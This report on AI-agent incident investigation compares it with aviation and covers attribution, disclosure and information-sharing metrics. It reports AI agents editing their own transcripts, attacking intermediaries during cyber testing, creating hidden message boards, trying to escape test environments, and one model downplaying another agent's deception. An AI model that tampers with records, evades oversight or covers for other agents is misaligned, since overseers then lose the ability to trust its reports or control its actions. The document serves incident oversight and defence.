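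AI investigators also have to consider whether the agents have altered the records. This is rarely a concern in aviation, because an aircraft's crew can't edit what a flight recorder has stored. Some of OpenAI's agents altered entries in their own transcripts. The alterations METR found were only small, obvious tests, and it thought extensive falsification was unlikely but could not rule it out. Developers could make transcripts more reliable by copying them, as the agents work, to a system the agents can't reach.

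#### Publication

The NTSB decides what to publish and when. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within twelve months if possible. METR published four weeks after agreeing on its terms, about the pace of a preliminary report.

Air-accident investigators also keep some evidence private. The NTSB does not release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. The same approach could work for an agent's reasoning, which may reveal how a company trains its models. But the NTSB chooses the passages itself, while OpenAI set METR's limit of thirty.

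US law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, although they can use facts the investigators collected. This gives companies less reason to resist a frank analysis of the cause. METR's report has no such protection, so OpenAI's lawyers had reason to read the drafts carefully.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so a report that takes a year can still prevent accidents. OpenAI had shut down its research model before METR arrived, and developers now release new models every few months. An AI investigation would have to publish urgent lessons within weeks and the full explanation later. It would also need people who understand both training and security, and a new agency would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

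### When outsiders find the incident first

An outside organisation may also find an incident before the developer does. Transluce warned about the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 September 2026, four months after the first attempt, and did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI.

Those four months show how long such activity can go unreported when the developer hasn't noticed it and the attack has done no obvious damage. They don't show that Transluce was slow, because outsiders may find traces long after the event.

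#### Attribution

An outsider usually has only the traces that an agent left on a public website or in the victim's logs. These may suggest that the intruder was an AI agent, for example because it worked very fast or left notes for other agents, but they are much weaker evidence of who was running it. Any of a developer's customers could have been using the same model, and anyone can download an open-weight one.

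Unusual habits don't reliably identify who is responsible either. OpenAI staff told METR that the models in the July incident had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, but METR notes that other companies' agents have reportedly done the same. An outsider who found such a board therefore couldn't attribute it to OpenAI's models on that basis alone. A human intruder could also copy the style of an AI agent to mislead investigators.

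The suspected developer can settle the question more easily by searching its records for connections to the victim's site at the relevant times. A match would be strong evidence, but finding none would be less conclusive, because the agents may have worked through someone else's server or the developer may not have kept the logs. The outsider can therefore ask which records the developer searched and for which dates.

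Until then, it is safer to report the finder's confidence separately for whether an AI agent was responsible, which model it was, and which company was running it. A finder might be nearly certain that an agent was responsible but only be guessing which company was running it.

#### Whom to tell first

As in any other incident, the finder should first tell the owner of the affected system. If the owner is a public body, the finder can contact the national cyber agency at the same time. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) asks organisations to report suspected incidents as soon as possible, so a finder doesn't have to wait until it knows who was responsible.

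The finder should then contact the suspected developer, ideally the same day, and ask it to preserve its logs. If several companies could be responsible, the finder can send all of them the same list of times and addresses. It should ask the victim's permission before including their name.

Telling the developer gives it time to prepare a defence, or even to delete evidence. The finder can reduce that risk by first leaving a dated copy of its findings with the victim or the cyber agency.

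#### When to publish

The finder can publish once the victim has checked its systems and closed any weakness the agents used. If the victim needs more time, the two can agree on a publication date, as they would for a software flaw. The suspected developer should get a few days to search its logs but should not be able to delay publication indefinitely.

Naming a developer requires stronger evidence than reporting the activity, because a wrong accusation could damage an innocent company and make the next warning less believable. A finder that is unsure can publish the traces and ask other site owners to look for them, which may produce the evidence it lacks. If it does name a company, it should include the company's reply and say how confident it is, as Transluce did with the Canadian government.

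Transluce later became an embedded assessor at OpenAI, a role in which it may not publish findings about internal-only models. If it found more traces on a public website and then learned inside OpenAI which model had left them, it might be free to publish the traces but not to identify the model. An assessor's contract should say that the assessor can still warn victims and publish evidence it found outside the company.

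### A case from the UK AI Security Institute

A government institute is better able to attribute an incident when it ran the agents itself. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, an incident report that Piracy Monitor lists in *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. The institute was testing how people could misuse models for cyberattacks, and had not expected the models to attack intermediaries on the way to their goal.

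According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the institute attributed 17 of the 19 malicious actions to Anthropic's Mythos and the other two to OpenAI's Sol. Both companies confirmed that their models were involved. OpenAI published a statement the same day, so readers could compare the two accounts.

The 17 actions alone do not show that Mythos is the more dangerous model. A fair comparison also depends on how many times the institute ran each model and on which tasks.

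Risky Bulletin did not blame either developer, which seems fair because the institute had set up the test. But this meant the institute was investigating its own mistake, as OpenAI was in July. The institute could ask a counterpart such as CAISI in the United States to review its logs and test setup. Government institutes have the technical staff and security clearances for this work, and a review by another country's institute would be more convincing than one by a colleague.

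### Terms to settle before investigators arrive

Most of these terms can go into a standing agreement, leaving only the questions and dates to settle when an incident occurs. The suggestions below draw on the work at OpenAI.

| Term | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | Include earlier warning signs, the company's own decisions and its planned repairs. Let investigators follow evidence outside the original dates, and let them publish a list of anything the company excludes. |
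| Data | Preserve all relevant logs at once. Select transcripts with a search rule that investigators can inspect, and give them a second set of records to test whether anything is missing. |
| Model access | Keep every model involved in a form that investigators can run safely, even if the company has withdrawn it. Provide a different model to help with the analysis. |
| Redaction | Limit redactions to trade secrets, security risks and other people's private information. Let investigators say what kind of material the company removed and whether it affected their conclusions. Name someone outside the project to settle disputes. |
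| Conflicts of interest | Publish any payments, free computing, personal ties, and past or planned work for the company. Record which changes to the draft the company requested. |
| Publication date | Set a date for the first findings and a fixed period for the company's comments, after which investigators may publish. Allow them to warn victims immediately. |

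## Judging whether a sharing arrangement works

It is harder to show that sharing a lesson prevented an incident than to establish why one happened, because nobody can observe the attack that would have occurred without the warning. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, credits sharing with safety improvements at its member companies, but has published no figures that outsiders could check.

A warning makes a recipient safer only if it arrives before the attack, includes something the recipient didn't know, and leads to an action that stops or limits the attack. A sharing group could ask its members to check this for a sample of warnings. For example, if a hospital blocks an address on Monday because of a warning and its logs show an attempted connection from that address on Wednesday, the warning probably helped, unless another security service had already listed the address.

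A controlled comparison would provide stronger evidence. The group could send routine warnings to a random half of its members immediately and to the rest a day later, then compare the number of successful attacks in each half. Delaying an urgent warning would be wrong, but many warnings are not urgent.

Comparing members with non-members is much less reliable. Health-ISAC's *We found in almost every case* publicises a claim that companies with data breaches were almost never members. But Health-ISAC also describes membership as evidence that a company is investing in protecting patients' data. Such companies might have had fewer breaches even without joining.

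### Four measures and how they mislead

Most groups will have to rely on simpler measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to warning | Hours from the first evidence to the first message to an affected party | A company that discovers incidents very late can still score well | Time from the start of the incident to its discovery |
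| Share of warnings acted on | Warnings that led to a search, block or repair, divided by warnings received | Irrelevant warnings lower the score; automatic blocking raises it, even when the warning is wrong | The share that were relevant, and the number of false alarms |
| Repeat incidents with the same cause | Incidents whose cause an earlier warning had described | The number falls if companies search less or describe causes differently | How many records each company searched, and who decided on the cause |
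| Balance between givers and receivers | Each member's share of the warnings sent and received | Members can send trivial warnings to look generous | Recipients' ratings of what they received |

The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured delay. In the Hugging Face case, the warning came about a day after OpenAI's first alert and about nine days after the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers. Averages also leave out incidents that nobody has found. A company that searches its old records and discovers a break-in from seven months ago will look slower than one that never searched.

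The share of warnings acted on depends on which warnings are counted. Suppose a company receives 100 warnings, 40 of which concern software it uses, and acts on 30. It has acted on 30% of all warnings, or 75% of the relevant ones. The 30% figure mostly reflects how well the senders chose their recipients.

Counting repeat incidents comes closest to measuring safety, but serious ones are rare enough that the count can fall by chance. If an industry averages four a year, it will have two or fewer in about one year out of four even if nothing has improved. A group would need to collect several years of data or count near misses as well.

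Equal contributions from members aren't necessarily desirable. A small clinic may have nothing to report and still need every warning it gets. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes judging contributions by quality instead of quantity, using four tests: whether an indicator is correct, whether it is relevant to other members, how much it reveals about an attack, and whether it adds anything new. Speed also matters, because an attacker may abandon an address within days.

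### The US government's automated feed

The US government has run a large sharing programme long enough to show how these measures work in practice. In 2016 CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators between participants' computers in real time. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security audits it every two years.

The 2024 audit found a steep decline. Between 2020 and 2022, participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The next audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extended the figures to 2024:

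| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The two columns have different explanations. Participation fell partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. In May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explaining why, and at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. CISA planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS, then reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace. The inspector general tried and failed to interview CISA's senior leaders about these decisions.

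The number of indicators fell mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. It had supplied about nine million, but withdrew because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. DHS OIG calculated that the platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. Even that may be too high, because the total combines the collections and the platform seems to have submitted the same indicators to both.

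A sharing arrangement may handle more indicators without becoming more useful. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), which covers 2019 and 2020, participants said most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. CISA reported that the volume of indicators grew by more than 162% over the same period, but the inspector general could not validate that figure.

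Participants later told CISA that the volume of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding ones relevant to their industry. Some of their security devices can store only a limited number. CISA now scores each indicator based on its own assessment, so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones.

Cost per indicator is as misleading as volume. CISA could not say what AIS had cost in 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 it put the running cost at about $1 million a month. At that rate, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to just over $1 in 2024, almost entirely because one company joined.

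The audits provide little evidence on whether AIS stopped any attacks. For the 2025 report, auditors asked 135 participants for their views and received ten replies, none from a federal agency. Those who replied found AIS useful, but participants who did not may have been less likely to reply. CISA did judge results once, in 2024, when it stopped sharing classified indicators because it decided that any successes did not justify the cost.

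An AI exchange with six members could depend even more heavily on one contributor. It could publish its largest contributor's share of contributions without naming the company, and ask departing members why they are leaving.

### What studies of sharing groups have found

Jin, Kim and colleagues note in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* that few empirical studies have examined how well shared data helps to prevent attacks. Most researchers measure something easier, such as how often people share. For *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, researchers sent a questionnaire to everyone in one ISAC and analysed data from 262 people. They tested whether trust, reputation, reciprocity, institutional barriers and the value of the information could explain how often and how intensively people shared. Such findings can help an ISAC get more contributions, but they can't determine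 whether those contributions prevent harm.

Contributions are usually very uneven. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) studied a platform that had 1,908 member organisations and was run by Luxembourg's computer emergency team. About 75% of the members had shared nothing with the whole community, though some may have shared within private groups. Ten organisations had supplied two thirds of the 39,639 threat records.

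Gillard and colleagues also measured how long members took to complete a record. In their statistical model, completion time was about a fifth shorter when the number of organisations on the platform doubled, and about a third shorter when the number of records an organisation had already completed doubled. Practice may therefore matter more than the size of the group.

The researchers did not establish that either factor caused the improvement. Membership grew steadily, so anything else that improved over the same period could produce a similar result. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from the data ending in February 2022. The researchers measured the time from a record's creation to its last edit, so a record from 2021 could show a delay of little more than a year, while one from 2012 could show ten.

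In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) asked the more useful question of whether a group told defenders anything new. They followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose more than 4,000 volunteers compiled a list of malicious internet domains. Existing abuse-detection services already knew of 58.4% of the listed domains. The services knew of only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19, the group's subject, but those domains made up less than 4% of the list.

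The group's quality control explains much of this. The group automatically checked submissions against VirusTotal, which combines results from many security scanners. This kept false alarms low, but it also rejected many of the volunteers' own submissions, presumably because the scanners had not seen those domains yet. A jailbreak exchange could make the same mistake if it accepted only techniques that several companies had already confirmed. It could instead test new submissions itself and publish the share that were new to recipients.

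### Two economic models

The uneven contributions raise the question of why a company would give away information it paid to produce. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each spend money to protect a set of data. When one shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. In the model, neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers a breach.

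In Gordon and colleagues' model, two firms that have to share security information each spend less on security, because each gets some protection from the other's work. Security may rise or fall, but both firms are better off. If sharing is voluntary, each firm does better by keeping its own information and using the other's, so both spend too little. Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing needs an additional incentive. Their model also implies that a fall in security spending doesn't necessarily mean the arrangement has failed, since a firm may be getting the same protection for less.

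Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) add competition for customers in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm if the information leaks, but customers also buy more when they see security improve. Under these assumptions, when one firm shares or invests more, the other has reason to do the same. Sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes, so competitors may gain more from it than companies in different markets.

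Which economic model fits AI developers better depends largely on whether customers notice who shares warnings. A bank choosing between two AI models might well prefer the developer that shares, but it can't tell which one does if the exchange keeps its members' contributions secret. Publishing contributions could create the reward that Gal-Or and Ghose assume. Gordon and colleagues' assumption that a rival's trouble has no effect also looks doubtful for AI. When Fable 5 went offline, its customers had a reason to try other developers' models.

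### When two companies can warn each other repeatedly

Companies that expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to share warnings, because a company that withholds one now may not receive one later. A small model shows when this reason is enough to make them share.

In each round, each of two companies has one warning that the other needs. Sending a warning costs the sender *c*, and receiving one is worth *b*, which is greater than *c*. The companies value the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one. If both always send their warnings, each gains *b* − *c* per round, and the whole series is worth:

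(*b* − *c*) + *d*(*b* − *c*) + *d*²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose a company that withholds a warning receives none in later rounds. It avoids the cost *c* in the current round and still receives the other company's warning, so it gains *b* once. Continuing to share is at least as good when (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *c*/*b*.

The table uses invented figures, with *b* = 10. Its last column assumes that the other company notices only half of the warnings its partner withholds, which changes the condition to *d* ≥ *c* / (*c* + ½(*b* − *c*)).

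| Cost of sending a warning | Gain per round if both share | Smallest *d* that sustains sharing | Smallest *d* if half of withheld warnings go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 9, because of legal exposure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

If *d* is the chance of another round, companies expect fewer than two rounds on average, including the current one, when *d* is 0.4, and ten when it is 0.9. Companies with a fairly uncertain future together can still sustain an exchange if sending a warning is a small burden, but they need a long and stable relationship if the burden is large. Legal protection helps by lowering *c*, but a law that keeps nearly expiring may also lower *d*.

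Meeting the condition makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two companies that expect nothing from each other will send nothing, however much they value the future. The model also leaves out false warnings, differences in size, and any advantage a company gets from a rival's trouble. Real companies might forgive one missed warning instead of ending the exchange. Most importantly, the model leaves out the benefits to everyone else. A warning might protect a thousand hospitals, but the two companies would ignore that benefit when deciding whether to send it. This is a reason for governments to subsidise sharing or require some warnings by law.

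### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began receiving the reports instead.

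The Open Secure AI Alliance modelled SAFE, its proposed exchange, on NASA's programme. Pilots report to NASA partly to prevent accidents and partly because reporting within ten days can qualify them for the FAA's waiver of penalties. The waiver applies even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, but it excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with a recent violation on record.

NASA's analysts include experienced pilots and air traffic controllers. They read every report, remove the names and study a fraction of the reports in detail. If they find an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, but cautions against using that number to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The number of accidents the programme has prevented is also hard to estimate, because aircraft, training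 and air traffic control have all improved since 1976.

An AI version would need to work differently. A pilot's report concerns one person's mistake, while an AI company's report may reveal a fault in a product worth billions of dollars. AI developers also have less to gain from a waiver of penalties, because few laws penalise them for near misses. They have more reason to fear lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw a model, so protecting near-miss reports from lawsuits would probably matter more to them than a waiver.

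Removing names also protects thousands of pilots better than it would protect a handful of frontier developers. An AI programme could therefore wait until several companies had sent similar reports before publishing what the reports had in common, and send urgent warnings separately. It could also accept reports from individual engineers and protect them from retaliation by their employers. That would be closer to the aviation model, and it would give the public another source when a company's leaders misunderstood a problem or did not want to report it.

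### Could people sort the reports?

An AI programme might receive many reports. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

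Reading that many short reports is feasible. At 20 minutes each, 30,000 reports would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. Investigating them is much harder. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total, on part of one incident. If one report in a hundred needed the same effort, the 300 investigations would occupy about 25 specialists for a year.

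Many of the reports would presumably describe the same behaviour. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 10,000 such runs would produce about 150 attempts. A developer could send one report with the rate, the test conditions and a few examples, and separately report any attempt that reached a real outside system.

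AI could do some of the remaining sorting, but it may miss the cases that matter, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it played down another agent's deception. People can check the AI's sorting by reading a random sample of the reports it marked as unimportant. If they read 300 and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reports marked as unimportant are serious. With almost 30,000 such reports, that could still mean nearly 300 serious incidents. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about 30 incidents, would require reading 3,000 reports without finding a serious one, which would take about 1,000 hours. A person should therefore read every report in which a model reached an outside organisation's systems, whatever the AI's rating.
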